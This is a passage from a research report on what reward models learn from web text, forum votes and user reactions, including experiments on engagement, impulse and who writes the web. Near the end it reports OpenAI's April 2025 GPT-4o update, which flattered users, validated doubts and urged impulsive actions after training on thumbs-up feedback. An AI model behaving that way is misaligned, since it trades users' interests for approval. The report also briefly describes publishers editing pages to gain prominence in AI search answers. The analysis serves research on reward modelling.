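Their most informative experiment for this question compares two scoring layers trained on different edits. They sorted the edited captions with CLIP, a separate model that scores how well a caption matches a picture. One layer learned from 15,000 pairs whose edits lowered the CLIP score the most, and the other from 15,000 pairs whose edits barely changed it. The two layers were practically tied on the main categories of one benchmark, at .603 and .597. The first was better at judging hallucinations, which are claims about things that aren't in the picture (78.4 to 72.0), and the second was better on reasoning (63.4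 to 56.8).

The split arose because CLIP can process only the first 77 tokens of a caption, and these captions average 150 words. In 43% of the pairs, the altered word came too late for CLIP to process, and the second scoring layer was trained on pairs of this kind. The two sets of training pairs therefore differed partly in whether the mistake came early or late in a caption. That difference in position, which doesn't reflect anyone's values, was enough to produce two reward models with different strengths and the same benchmark score.

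The scoring layer trained with human captions as chosen and machine captions as rejected learned to recognise human authorship. It agreed with only 36% of the labels on a benchmark where guessing gets 50%. When it picked the best of 16 machine-written captions, 41% to 43% of its picks mentioned an object that wasn't in the picture, compared with 37% to 41% of random picks. Continuation training on ordinary web pages avoids this problem because the chosen and rejected texts come from the same pool of writers. A developer who used web text as chosen and machine-written text as rejected would have the same problem.

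Finally, Li and colleagues trained on a language model's own mistakes. They sampled 16 responses to each prompt, checked them automatically, and paired correct responses with wrong ones, which gave 3,462 pairs. For captions, they checked whether the objects mentioned were known to be in the photograph. The captions picked by a scoring layer trained on these pairs mentioned absent objects 5.1 percentage points less often than the language model's default captions did (95% interval 3.1 to 7.1). The scoring layers trained on edited captions were no better than the default.

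On VL-RewardBench, however, the more useful scoring layer did worse, with 61.5% against 67.9%. It was even worse at judging hallucinations on that benchmark, although reducing them was its main strength in practice. Li and colleagues explain that benchmark pairs usually contain other models' responses with errors that annotators chose, which resemble edited captions more than they resemble one language model's typical mistakes. The positive result also has a weakness, because the same check supplied the training labels and measured the improvement. The chosen captions may have avoided mentioning absent objects partly by being less informative.

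### Scoring with a model's own probabilities

Li and colleagues at Nanjing University tested whether a language model's existing probabilities agree with other people's labels. They used Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct to score responses with the likelihood reward. On RM-Bench, a benchmark of paired responses, the likelihood reward reached 70.2%, and the best of four trained reward models reached 70.1%. Three other methods that used the same Qwen model as a judge without further training got between 44.2% and 64.6%. They call these results initial.

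The likelihood reward and the best trained model tied on average, but their scores differed widely by category. The likelihood reward scored 84.7% on chat, against 71.2% for the trained model, but it was behind on mathematics (56.7% against 62.1%) and code (53.2% against 59.4%).

RM-Bench also varies the style of the responses. The likelihood reward picked the better response 86.9% of the time when that response was also longer or more elaborately formatted, but only 49.4% of the time, about the same as guessing, when the worse response had the more elaborate style. This is a little surprising, because adding up log-probabilities should favour short responses. The best trained reward model scored 89.0% and 46.6% in the same two cases, so preference data hadn't removed the weakness.

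The main problem with treating this result as evidence about web text is again that the model was instruction-tuned. Its probabilities reflect what its developer trained it to write as well as what it learned from the web. The strong result on chat may therefore reflect the preferences of the people who helped make Qwen a good chat model, which its probabilities already contained. Finding out what the web contributes would require running the same test on the version of Qwen without instruction tuning.

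Li and colleagues also show that a sentence or two in the prompt can determine whose preferences the likelihood reward reflects. They used a dataset in which the preferred response depends on the field, such as academic work or entertainment, and put a description of one field into the prompt. With the academic description, the score agreed with 76.9% of the academic labels. With the entertainment description, the same model's score agreed with 30.4% of those academic labels, although it did well on entertainment questions. The model has learned several groups' preferences, so it seems wrong to describe what it prefers without saying which instructions it was given.

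In the last experiment, Li and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on mathematics problems to raise its own likelihood reward. Its average score on five mathematics tests rose from 33.0 to 38.8. Before this training, it sometimes failed to solve a problem and then produced nonsense or stray code. In the example they print, the trained model gives a short, clear solution. They prove that repeating the procedure would not improve the model further, because the trained model is already optimal for its own reward.

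Unlike Fan and colleagues, they report no run with an untrained or random reward, so it's hard to tell how much the particular reward mattered. Maximising a model's own probabilities makes it favour the answers it was already most likely to give. Sampling less randomly has a similar effect, so a comparison with that would have been useful. The most likely answer is often the right one in mathematics, but on a question about supplements it might be whatever most web pages say.

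### Sensitivity to wording

Li and colleagues tested what such a score responds to by making small edits to machine-written captions that left them true. A score based on log-probability preferred the original wording 91% of the time. Their smallest trained scoring layer preferred it 51% of the time, close to the even split one would want between equally accurate captions.

The same kind of score agreed with only 53% to 57% of the VL-RewardBench labels, but it could still be useful for choosing between answers. On 500 hard questions about pictures, using it to pick one of 16 samples gave a correct answer 76.0% of the time, compared with 66.8% for the most common answer among the samples and 77.6% for the best trained scoring layer.

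In a more controlled study of the general problem, Razin et al. turned each of six language models, with 1 to 8 billion parameters, into two reward models, using the same preference pairs and loss. One had a dedicated scoring layer, and the other scored a response by how much training had changed its log-probability.

The models that relied on probabilities were usually less accurate on new examples from the same dataset, and they were also less accurate when the responses were paraphrased or translated. Razin et al. attribute this to how the two kinds of model learn. When a model has a dedicated scoring layer, raising the score of one response tends to raise the scores of others with a similar internal representation. Training a model that relies on probabilities acts more directly on the response's tokens, so the score of a response that means the same in different words may not rise and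 can even fall.

Razin et al. tested an alternative explanation, that probability-based reward models have to learn to write good answers as well as recognise them. They used a puzzle that asks for a route that visits every point of a network once and returns to the start. Such a route is easy to check but can be very hard to find. The probability-based reward model couldn't produce a single correct route, but it distinguished correct routes from incorrect ones 99.3% of the time, compared with 98.0% for the dedicated scoring layer. Having to generate answers therefore wasn't what held the probability-based models back.

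The disadvantage didn't extend to new subjects. On mathematics and code, the probability-based models did as well as the others or better. Both kinds of model had also learned from labelled preference pairs, unlike the likelihood reward, so the finding may not fully apply to it. Still, the finding and the 91% figure both suggest that a score can depend heavily on exact wording. If it does, part of what looks like a preference for some content may only be a preference for the usual way of phrasing it.

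### What agreement with a benchmark shows

A benchmark score measures how well a reward model agrees with the people or models that labelled the benchmark, but it doesn't show why they agree. A web-trained reward model might match the labels because it learned what people value, because it learned to match responses to prompts, or because the responses labelled as better share some irrelevant feature.

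*IsoVRBench* (2026) gives an example of an irrelevant feature from reward models for video. In the preference benchmarks it examines, knowing only which two programs had generated the videos was enough to predict between 74.1% and 78.2% of the labels. The paper's own reward model, trained without human labels, agreed with 71.5% of the labels on one such benchmark, while a comparable model trained on human preferences agreed with 73.2%. On another benchmark, which included video generators that the human-trained model hadn't seen, the model trained without labels did better, at 60.1% against 56.3%. The human-trained model had apparently learned, in part, which generators people preferred. A reward model trained without human labels can therefore score lower on a benchmark because it hasn't learned to favour particular generators.

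A reward model can also be useful despite low accuracy. *Unsupervised Process Reward Models* (2026) trains reward models, without labels, to score individual steps of a solution, and finds that they can guide a language model well even when they don't locate mistakes perfectly.

A gain on the safety part of RewardBench shows that a reward model moved closer to the policy of the benchmark's builders, who decided which requests a model should refuse. Refusing a dangerous request is a question of values, and someone who wanted the answer on impulse might later be glad not to have received it, but nobody asked users what they thought on reflection. I expect many people would endorse most of the builders' policy, though the benchmark doesn't measure whether they do.

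### Moral questions and the missing experiment

In *Unsupervised Elicitation of Moral Values from Language Models*, Alizadeh, Gilardi and Samei (2026) ran the closest thing to a test on considered values. They gave language models claims such as "It's polite to quit a job with no notice" and used an algorithm to label each claim true or false without human help. The algorithm starts with a few random labels. It then changes labels one at a time, mostly keeping changes that make the labels easier for the language model to predict from one another and that remove contradictions.

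For all four language models, the resulting labels agreed with at least 81% of human judgments on a sample of 2,024 claims. Further training on these labels worked about as well as training on human ones, and sometimes better. This is evidence that a model trained mainly to predict text contains a good deal of information about moral opinion, and it is cleaner than the Qwen evidence because none of the four models had been instruction-tuned. On another benchmark, the accuracy of an 8-billion-parameter Llama model rose from 65% to 86% on everyday moral questions, but only from 52% to 60% on comparisons of how pleasant two situations are.

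The experiments still used the opinions of paid crowd workers and forum users as the standard of comparison. The first dataset was presented as a record of participants' views, not as a guide to what is right. The second keeps only cases where most raters agreed, which is sensible for a benchmark but removes many of the questions on which a quick reaction and a considered judgment would differ. The algorithm also looks for labels that are consistent with each other, and labels that reflect a widespread prejudice can be consistent. In this case the results were encouraging, since models with the algorithm made fewer errors than the same models without it when asked whether people of different backgrounds have the same rights.

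Alizadeh and colleagues extracted judgments from language models but didn't train a reward model on web pages. A brief search found no experiment that trains a reward model on value-laden web text, such as advice about debt, dieting or relationships, and compares the model's scores with people's reflective judgments.

Such an experiment looks feasible. Researchers could start from a plain base model, train it as a reward model on advice pages, and have the same people judge pairs of responses twice, first quickly and then a week later with the relevant facts. They would also record which response in each pair earns its publisher more money. They could then check which of the three sets of labels the reward model's scores match best, and compare the results with those of an untrained reward model to see what the base model contributed. The test depends on pairs where the three sets of labels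 disagree, and mathematics provides very few of them.

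## Field evidence on impulse in online posts, votes and clicks

Several research teams have compared platforms' detailed records of what users do with what the same users say they want. Most of this work concerns readers, who scroll, click and vote, whereas a reward model trained on web text learns from writers. Readers' impulses matter to such a model only if they affect what people write. Writers can also act on impulse, but there is less evidence about this.

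### Two selves sharing one user

*The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) models a user as having both an impulsive self and a reflective self. It introduces the model with the example of a party guest who eats nearly a whole bowl of potato chips. The host might conclude that the guest loves chips and refill the bowl, but the guest may be hoping that somebody takes it away.

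The user views items on a platform one after another. While the reflective self is interested, it values each item at v on average, and the user gives up W, the value of doing something else, to view each one. After each item, the reflective self stays interested with probability q. The impulsive self reacts only to the item on the screen. With probability p, that item triggers the impulsive self, and the user moves to the next one before the reflective self can decide. Kleinberg and colleagues call p the "moreishness" of the content.

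A session then has two parts. The reflective self stays interested for 1/(1 − q) items on average and gains v − W from each. After that, the impulsive self keeps the user there for another p/(1 − p) items on average, each of which costs W and brings the reflective self nothing. Adding the two parts gives

average session length = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

average welfare = (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p)

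The reflective self also decides whether to visit, so the user stays away if the expected welfare is negative. The numbers below are invented and use W = 1 and v = 1.4.

| Content | p | q | Items viewed | Welfare |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Starting point | 0 | 0.80 | 5 | 2.0 |
| Interesting for longer | 0 | 0.83 | 6 | 2.4 |
| Harder to stop | 0.50 | 0.80 | 6 | 1.0 |
| Harder still | 0.67 | 0.80 | 7 | 0 |
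| Beyond that | 0.75 | 0.80 | 0 | 0 |

A platform that lengthens sessions from five items to six can't tell from session length whether it has raised the user's welfare from 2.0 to 2.4 or lowered it to 1.0. If it keeps making the content harder to stop consuming, engagement rises until the user suddenly quits.

In this model, moreish content can make users better off. Suppose that each increase in p brings an equal increase in v, because content that hooks people is often also more enjoyable. As p rises from 0 to about 0.55, sessions grow from 5 items to 6.2 and welfare grows from 2.0 to 3.5. Beyond that, welfare falls as sessions keep growing, and it reaches zero at about 11 items, when the user quits.

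Kleinberg and colleagues prove that if the most engaging content isn't the best for the user, it must either be more moreish than the best content or hold the user's interest for longer while giving less value per item. A long series of instructional videos can do the second without any impulse, when one short video would have been enough. They also prove that maximising engagement is nearly harmless when no content is very moreish and all of it has about the same value. If moreishness (p) never exceeds 0.05, value (v) stays within 0.02 of 1.4 and the best content holds users for five items, their bound limits the loss of welfare to about 0.27.

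The model assumes that the platform's only goal is to make its users happy. The harm comes from treating engagement as preference, so it could arise even on a site without advertising. The model also gives priority to what users prefer on reflection, as this report's definitions do.

### What it takes to steer a system that learns from engagement

A user aware of this problem could try to train the platform by ignoring tempting content. Shirali (2025), in *The Burden of Interactive Alignment with Inconsistent Preferences*, works out how hard that is. In the paper's model, the user's reflective self decides whether to start an item, and the impulsive self decides how long to stay with it.

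Suppose that a tempting item holds the user for 10 minutes and a more rewarding one for 4. A system that maximises minutes will offer the tempting item as long as the user starts it more than 40% of the time, because 40% of 10 is 4. Each time the user refuses, they miss whatever small pleasure the tempting item would have given. The system also can't at first distinguish this user from the many others who really do prefer the tempting item.

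Shirali shows that users must plan beyond a critical horizon to steer the system towards what they value. Otherwise, they end up serving the system's objective. This horizon can be long, but it becomes much shorter if users can signal disinterest through a small, visible effort, such as an extra click that brings them no benefit. These theoretical results assume a perfectly rational reflective self, and real people would probably find steering harder.

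People whose writing ends up in a training corpus can't steer the reward model even in this limited way, because they wrote the text before anyone trained on it. Someone who posts in anger can at most delete the post before a crawler copies it.

### How much reading is impulsive

The best estimate of the size of the self-control problem comes from an experiment by Allcott, Gentzkow and Song (2021), reported in *Digital Addiction*. About 2,000 American adults installed an app that recorded screen time on their Android phones. The study covered Facebook, Instagram, Twitter, Snapchat, YouTube and web browsers, so it included some ordinary web reading.

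A randomly chosen group could set daily time limits for each app. Changes took effect only the next day, and in most cases users couldn't override a limit on the spot. Although nobody paid them to, 78% set limits that constrained them and kept using them into the final weeks. The group's use of the six apps fell by 22 minutes a day, or 16%, over 12 weeks. Participants were willing to give up an average of $4.20 for three weeks of access to the limits.

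Allcott and colleagues separately paid some participants $2.50 for each hour they cut from their use over three weeks. Use fell by 56 minutes a day while the payments lasted. It was still 19 minutes a day lower in the three weeks after they stopped, and 12 minutes lower in the three weeks after that, which suggests that using these apps is partly a habit. Because of this habit, a lapse in self-control today also increases later use, so the total effect of self-control problems is larger than 22 minutes. Using a model, Allcott and colleagues estimate the total at 48 minutes a day, or 31% of use. Allcott, Gentzkow and Song (2026) still give a figure of about one third for social media in a policy brief.

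The 31% estimate depends on assumptions about how demand responds to price and how quickly habits fade. The participants had chosen to join a study about phone use, and the experiment took place early in the coronavirus pandemic. Even so, the evidence that many people want to use these apps less is strong, because many participants acted on that wish repeatedly for three months.

The extra use was less clearly a mistake in the economists' sense, which requires some misunderstanding. Participants underestimated their future use by only about 6 minutes a day, or 4%. Most seem to have known what they would do and wished they would do something else. The estimate also implies that more than two thirds of the time people spent on some very tempting apps did not result from poor self-control.

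### What ranking by engagement selects

Screen time doesn't show which content people would rather not have seen. For *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media*, Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2025) recruited 806 American Twitter users in February 2023 and asked them about individual tweets. They collected two sets for each user: the first ten tweets that Twitter's ranking algorithm would have shown, and the ten most recent from accounts the user followed. Participants saw both sets mixed together in random order and reported how each tweet made them feel and whether they wanted to see tweets like it.

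The second set matters because people choose whom to follow, and a taste for angry accounts could make a feed angry. That taste did not fully explain the anger. In a 2023 preprint, Milli, Carroll and colleagues report that the algorithm's tweets expressed more anger than the recent tweets from accounts the user followed, by 0.47 standard deviations, and more hostility towards the user's political opponents, by 0.24. Reading the algorithm's tweets also left participants feeling worse about those opponents, by 0.17.

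Participants did not prefer the political tweets that the algorithm selected. Twitter's own randomised experiments had found that people spend more time on the platform with the algorithm than with the chronological feed, so the preferences people state seem to differ from those their time on the platform suggests, at least on politics. Participants reported feeling happier after reading the algorithm's tweets, as Milli and colleagues had expected, but they also reported more anger, sadness and anxiety, where the researchers had expected less.

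A survey answer given just after reading a tweet is only a rough measure of considered preference. People may say what sounds respectable, or they may still dislike their opponents on reflection. Milli and colleagues built a third feed from the tweets each participant said they valued most. This feed was less angry and less hostile, but it may also have contained more of what participants already agreed with.

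### From reading to replying

Replies connect readers' behaviour to training data because they are text that somebody could later collect. Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2026), in *Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions*, studied 715 American users of X (formerly Twitter). Participants rated the importance of 19 basic values, such as caring and tradition, and a language model labelled the values expressed in the posts in their feeds. The researchers then calculated rank correlations, which run from −1 to 1, between each participant's own values and those in the posts.

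| What the posts have in common | Correlation with the user's values |
| --- | --- |
| They come from accounts the user follows | 0.30 |
| X's algorithm promotes them | −0.15 |
| The user reposted them | 0.41 for Democrats, 0.28 for Republicans |
| The user liked them | 0.25 for Democrats, 0.22 for Republicans |
| The user replied to them | −0.07 for Democrats, 0.06 for Republicans |

People follow, like and repost what fits their values, but their values have almost no bearing on what they reply to. Epstein and colleagues think people often reply to confront a post, and that X's algorithm then shows them more of what they objected to. According to documentation from 2023, the algorithm gives a predicted reply up to 27 times the weight of a predicted like. Epstein and colleagues note that their study doesn't establish this mechanism. The evidence on replies is also limited, because the engagement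 data contain 961 events from 149 people and only 6.8% of events were replies, which would be about 65.

The correlations describe the posts that people replied to, not their replies. Someone who cares deeply about kindness may reply to a cruel post because it is cruel, and the reply may express that value well. A reward model trained on the thread would learn from the reply, so a low correlation doesn't show that the model would learn values the writer rejects.

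Confrontation more clearly affects how much text exists about each subject. If a cruel post draws forty replies and a helpful one draws two, a reward model gets more training in scoring arguments than in scoring thanks, even if every writer was sincere.

### Impulse and reward among writers

Writers also learn what to write from readers' reactions. William Brady and colleagues (2021), in *How social learning amplifies moral outrage expression in online social networks*, analysed 12.7 million tweets by 7,331 users. Users who received more likes and shares for expressing outrage were more likely to express it again. Observational data can't fully separate the effect of feedback from other events, such as a scandal that makes everybody angrier and more active, so the researchers also ran two experiments with 240 participants in total. In these, people learned to express more outrage when it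 brought them positive feedback.

Much of that outrage reflects what this report calls a producer incentive, because likes give the writer standing, and the writer may be calm. When readers like a furious tweet on impulse, they give someone else a reason to write the next one deliberately. Neither the readers' impulse nor the writer's calculation can be seen in the text.

Votes influence later votes too. In *Social Influence Bias* (2013), Lev Muchnik, Sinan Aral and Sean Taylor randomly gave some of 101,281 new comments on a news site an upvote, gave others a downvote and left the rest alone. An added upvote made the next voter 32% more likely to vote the comment up and raised its final rating by 25% on average. An added downvote had no lasting effect, because other users corrected it.

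The comments in each group were equally good on average, so differences in quality don't explain the 25% increase. The first vote is an ancillary condition, and its effect carries over into any preference labels based on vote totals. If two comments would have ended with 10 and 11 votes, an early upvote on the lower one could raise its total to 12.5 and reverse their order. An early upvote would be much less likely to reverse a pair with totals of 10 and 40.

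The most direct evidence that people write on impulse comes from people who later regretted what they wrote. In *"I regretted the minute I pressed share"*, Yang Wang, Gregory Norcie and colleagues (2011) studied 569 American Facebook users through interviews, diaries and surveys. People regretted posts that dealt with sensitive subjects, expressed strong sentiment, or contained lies or secrets. Some had posted while highly emotional, or without thinking about their reasons or the consequences.

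Other regrets had different causes, such as wanting to look good or having the wrong person read a post. A joke that causes trouble only because an employer saw it may be exactly what the writer wanted to tell their friends. The study collected regrets without measuring how common they are, so it shows that people write impulsively but not how much of the web is impulsive writing.

### Reward models trained on forum votes

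Continuation training ignores the votes on a forum page, but other researchers have used them as labels. In 2021, for example, Amanda Askell and colleagues at Anthropic trained a reward model on forum data before refining it with human ratings. They found that the forum training reduced the number of ratings needed to reach a given accuracy, although they tested this with only about 5,000 human preference samples.

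Wang, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *WorldPM*, took the idea much further. They paired answers to the same question and marked the one with more net votes as chosen. To decide which forum to use, they trained the same 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on 800,000 pairs from each of three sites. These are its accuracies on three benchmarks, the first of which records the choices of people using chatbots:

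| Source of votes | Chatbot users' choices | RewardBench | RM-Bench |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Stack Exchange | 62.8 | 84.4 | 72.5 |
| Quora | 60.2 | 69.0 | 60.9 |
| Reddit | 55.1 | 77.0 | 60.7 |
| Stack Exchange, mathematics only | 62.9 | 83.3 | 75.0 |

All four versions learned from strangers' votes online, but the choice of site made a difference of up to 15 points. On Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer sites, people mostly want a solution that works, and voters can often check whether it does. On Reddit, people also vote for what amuses them. The gap could therefore arise because Stack Exchange votes contain more considered judgment. But the benchmarks also include many technical questions, which would favour Stack Exchange even if its votes were no more considered. On chatbot users' choices, which cover a wider range of questions, Stack Exchange led Quora by only 2.6 points.

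Votes seem to contain information that continuation training does not capture. Fan and colleagues' web-trained reward model, built on an instruction-tuned Qwen model of similar size, scored 73.8 on RewardBench, while the one trained on Stack Exchange votes scored 84.4. The comparison is rough because the two were trained on very different amounts and kinds of text.

Wang and colleagues then trained models with up to 72 billion parameters on 15 million Stack Exchange pairs. More training steadily improved the models' ability to spot answers that were well written but wrong or off topic. On questions with a correct answer, the largest model improved throughout, while the smallest didn't generalise. On tests of subjective preference, however, more votes didn't help models of any size, and some results got worse.

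Style explains part of this. Voters on Stack Exchange tend to prefer longer answers, and early in training the model relied on length even more than the voters did. It was right on 82% of the pairs where the longer answer had won but only 57% of those where the shorter one had. With more data it improved on the second group without getting worse on the first, so it relied less on length. This hurt its scores on the subjective tests that reward length. After Wang and colleagues corrected for style, the largest model beat the medium-sized one on most of the subjective tests, but more training data still didn't help.

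The researchers suspect that the preferences of forum voters conflict with those of the people and models that labelled the tests. If so, collecting more votes gives a better estimate of what Stack Exchange voters like, which may not be what other people like. The large vote-trained models were still a useful starting point for training on human ratings, particularly when ratings were few. With about 7,000 rated comparisons, starting from the vote-trained version raised a 7-billion-parameter model's accuracy at detecting attractive but wrong answers from 78.9% to 86.6%. With 800,000 comparisons, the gain was about 2 percentage points.

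### Reward models trained on reactions to chatbots

Chatbot conversations contain reactions from the person who asked the question, whereas forum votes mostly come from other people. *WildReward* examined 10,000 of these conversations before building its dataset. The user's next message expressed no opinion about the answer 82% of the time, a negative one 17% of the time and a positive one only 1% of the time, since people usually comment only when something goes wrong.

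To find more positive examples, they counted a relevant follow-up question as a sign of satisfaction. This is often reasonable, but a follow-up question is also a form of engagement. A student may ask a second question because the first answer was interesting or unclear. Under Kleinberg and colleagues' model, the student may also ask because the answer was hard to stop reading.

*WildReward* also found that users complained when a chatbot had rightly refused a request. A language model reviewed the complaints and identified about 572 that it considered unjustified, or 0.3% of the final 186,000 examples. Correcting these examples raised the share of cases in which the smaller reward model preferred a proper refusal to a harmful answer from 28.5% to 90.4%. On harmless requests, however, the model's accuracy at preferring a helpful answer fell from 97.0% to 72.0%.

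Some of those complaints may have been impulsive, and others may have come from people who would still want the answer after a week's thought, but the correction didn't distinguish between them. It replaced the users' judgment with a language model's view of which requests a chatbot should refuse. That may well be right, since other people could be harmed, but it means the trained model's preferences about safety came largely from the filter rather than from the 186,000 reactions.

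When users don't click on or copy an answer, it is hard to tell what they thought of it. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) propose a method called ImplicitRM to deal with this problem in *Unbiased Reward Modeling from Implicit Feedback for LLM Alignment*. They assume that a user copies an answer only if the user likes it and is in a situation where copying makes sense. An answer that nobody copied may therefore be bad, or it may be a pleasant remark that no one had a reason to copy.

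Suppose that 40 of 100 people copy a factual answer and 8 of 100 copy a casual reply. Counting copies makes the factual answer look five times as good. But if 80% of satisfied users copy factual answers and 10% copy casual replies, then 50 people liked the factual answer and 80 liked the casual reply. ImplicitRM estimates both the chance that a user likes a response and the chance that a satisfied user would act, for example by copying it. It uses the two estimates to judge how likely it is that a user who took no action liked the response.

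The data show only the product of the two chances, so the 8 copies would also fit a reply that 10% of people liked and 80% of those people copied. Wang and colleagues prove that their method is unbiased if its estimates of these hidden causes are correct, but the product can't establish whether they are. In tests, the method recovered preferences better than the alternatives. On a safety dataset, it explained 79% of the variation in the true labels, compared with 55% for a method that treated silence as dislike. Wang and colleagues simulated the clicks and silences in these tests from datasets with known ratings, so the results don't show how well the method would work on real users.

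Even if it worked perfectly, ImplicitRM would not correct for impulse. It assumes that every copy or click shows a real preference, and Wang and colleagues leave noisy positive feedback, such as misclicks, to future work. In the two-selves model, ImplicitRM would treat a click by the impulsive self as proof that the user liked the response. The method can recover the preferences of people who gave no feedback, but it can't identify which self produced a copy or click.

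### The April 2025 update to GPT-4o

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT, that gave users' reactions more influence over the model. According to OpenAI, the new version flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them towards impulsive actions. OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions late on 27 April and began restoring the previous version the next day.

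OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) says the update combined several changes, including better use of memory, fresher data and an additional reward signal from the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. OpenAI believes that together these changes weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery, and that user feedback probably made this worse because users sometimes favour agreeable answers. Its earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, explains more simply that the company had focused too much on short-term feedback.

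OpenAI's automated tests of the new version looked good, and the small group of users who tried it before release seemed to like it. But some expert testers, who spend a lot of time with each model, thought its behaviour felt slightly off. OpenAI released it anyway because of the positive signals from users, and later called this the wrong decision.

This episode fits the two-selves model well, because a thumbs-up takes a second and records how an answer feels at that moment, when praise feels good. But it is limited evidence about impulse. OpenAI described its explanation as an early assessment and didn't publish a comparison with a version trained without the thumbs data, so nobody outside the company can tell how much of the flattery came from that data. The expert testers were also judging whether the model behaved as OpenAI intended, not what users would want on reflection.

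A reward model trained only on web text would not repeat this particular failure, because the people who wrote the text weren't reacting to the model's answers or trying to please the person now asking the question. But they were often trying to please somebody else, and Brady and colleagues' results suggest that they learned to do this from much the same kind of signal.

### Text written with care

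Much online writing is more deliberate than an angry tweet. Strangers revise Wikipedia articles for years and argue about single sentences on the discussion pages. Programmers correct a manual when readers report that an instruction doesn't work. Even the writer of an ordinary forum answer faces replies from people who disagree. Such text probably reflects people's considered preferences better than most records of behaviour do.

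The field studies offer some support for this. X users followed and reposted what fitted their values, and both are ways of choosing which of other people's writing to keep around. Users of the news site corrected unfair downvotes, but not unfair upvotes. A reward model trained on votes from a site where people check each other's answers did better than ones trained on votes from more casual sites. None of these studies measured how carefully people write ordinary web pages, so we don't know how much of the web this defence applies to. Careful writing also doesn't always serve the reader, since good copywriters revise their advertisements too.

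Applying the social media results to a whole web corpus would be wrong, because Facebook posts and tweets are short, quick and public, and get immediate feedback, all of which encourages impulse. The mathematical pages that Fan and colleagues used have almost none of these features. The person who worked out the height of the room probably didn't write the answer on impulse, though a student may copy it on impulse.

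Reward models compare responses to the same prompt, so the share of impulsive text after a particular kind of prompt matters more than its share of the whole corpus. Suppose that 4% of all replies in a corpus are insults and 60% are calm, but that after an insult, 70% are insults and 30% are calm. If each kind had one standard wording, the likelihood reward would give the insult a 70% chance of beating the calm reply. The association score that continuation training is designed to learn would give it a 97% chance, because insults are much more common after insults than elsewhere. The same 4% would make hardly any difference on a question about geometry.

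The social media findings should therefore carry over best to prompts that resemble social media posts, such as those about quarrels, grievances or politics, or those seeking reassurance. Such material may be a small part of the web, but it is a significant part of what people bring to chatbots. After the GPT-4o episode, OpenAI reported that many people had started using ChatGPT for deeply personal advice, which it hadn't seen as much of a year earlier.

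## Measurements of who writes web text and what pays for it

Social media posts are only a small part of what developers collect from the web. In *Organize the Web*, Wettig, Lo and colleagues (2025) sorted 200 billion tokens from Common Crawl by topic and page type, after removing duplicates and obvious junk. They had a large language model label 80,000 pages, then trained smaller models on those labels to classify the rest. On pages where the large model was confident, the smaller model chose the same page type 92% of the time.

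The table gives the share of the corpus in percent for some of the 24 types. The last two columns show the shares that remain after two popular quality filters, FineWeb-Edu and DCLM.

| Type of page | Whole corpus | After FineWeb-Edu | After DCLM |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Personal blogs | 22.9 | 16.2 | 26.0 |
| Product pages | 11.5 | 4.1 | 2.8 |
| News articles | 9.0 | 6.7 | 3.9 |
| Comment sections and discussion forums | 8.3 | 4.4 | 12.4 |
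| Encyclopedia-style articles | 3.6 | 15.2 | 6.9 |
| Organisations' announcements | 3.4 | 2.6 | 0.6 |
| Academic writing | 2.7 | 9.7 | 4.9 |
| Spam and short advertisements | 2.2 | 0.5 | 1.4 |
| User reviews | 1.9 | 0.2 | 1.2 |
| Organisations' descriptions of themselves | 1.7 | 1.4 | 0.3 |
| Question-and-answer forums | 0.8 | 1.2 | 2.6 |

Product pages, spam, and organisations' announcements and descriptions of themselves, which exist largely to promote something, make up 18.8% of the corpus. This share is a poor guide to how much of the text somebody paid for, because the product category includes university course descriptions, personal bloggers can earn commission on everything they recommend, and paid journalists write most news articles.

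Mathematics makes up a small share of web text. Wettig and colleagues count it under science and technology, which accounts for 4.1% of the text, compared with 8.1% for entertainment, 7.5% for finance and business and 6.5% for health. The main experiments on continuation training therefore used an unusual kind of web text.

Most pages come from small sites. *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (Visokay, Pan and colleagues, 2026) ranked domains by how many well-connected sites link to them. In August 2026, the lowest-ranked 99% of domains held 70.5% of the pages with enough text to analyse. These domains include those of a dog-walking service in Louisville, a Swedish rabbit breeder and a French roofing contractor.

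### A few people write most of it

Most people who use sites where anyone can post do not post. In *The 1% Rule in Four Digital Health Social Networks* (2014), Trevor van Mierlo found that the most active 1% of members wrote about three quarters of the posts on support forums for problem drinking, depression, panic and smoking. In 2019, the Pew Research Center found that the most active 10% of American adults on Twitter produced 80% of all tweets from American adults.

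This matters because the training objectives count texts, not people. Suppose that the most active 1% of a smoking forum's members write 75% of its posts, and that 70% of their posts recommend quitting all at once, compared with 30% of everyone else's. Then 60% of all posts recommend it. If each group's posts reflect its members' views, only about 30% of members would. The posts are therefore a poor estimate of what members prefer, though not necessarily bad advice for a reader, since the people who post most may be the ones who have managed to quit.

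The writers differ from the population in other ways. In *The Wikipedia Gender Gap Revisited*, Benjamin Mako Hill and Aaron Shaw (2013) estimated that about 16% of Wikipedia's editors were women, after correcting a 2008 survey for differences in who responded. In *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora*, Jesse Dodge and colleagues (2021) found that 51.3% of the pages in C4, an English corpus made from Common Crawl, were hosted in the United States. India, which has one of the largest English-speaking populations, hosted only 3.4% as many pages as the United States. Hosting is a rough measure of where writers live, because an Indian writer may use an American server, but this seems unlikely to explain a gap of that size.

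Visokay and colleagues estimate that in August 2026, 35.9% of pages were only in English and 25.0% combined English with another language. English therefore appears on about 61% of pages, while roughly a fifth of the world's people speak it.

### Commissions and reviews

*Is Google Getting Worse?* (Bevendorff et al., 2024) tracked the results of 7,392 product-review searches on Google, Bing and DuckDuckGo for a year. Most results contained affiliate links, although only a small share of product reviews on the web did. Pages that relied more on affiliate marketing tended to have simpler text.

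These results describe the pages shoppers see when they search. A crawled corpus that samples pages without regard to search rank should contain a smaller share of affiliate reviews than the first page of Google does. The study also covered only product reviews, where commissions are common. Simple text can still be good product advice.

Publishers now have a reason to write for language models as well. In *GEO*, Pranjal Aggarwal and colleagues (2024) tested ways of editing web pages to make them more prominent in the answers of AI search tools. Edits such as adding quotations and statistics raised a page's visibility by up to 40%. Some of these edits might also help human readers, but publishers have a reason to make them either way.

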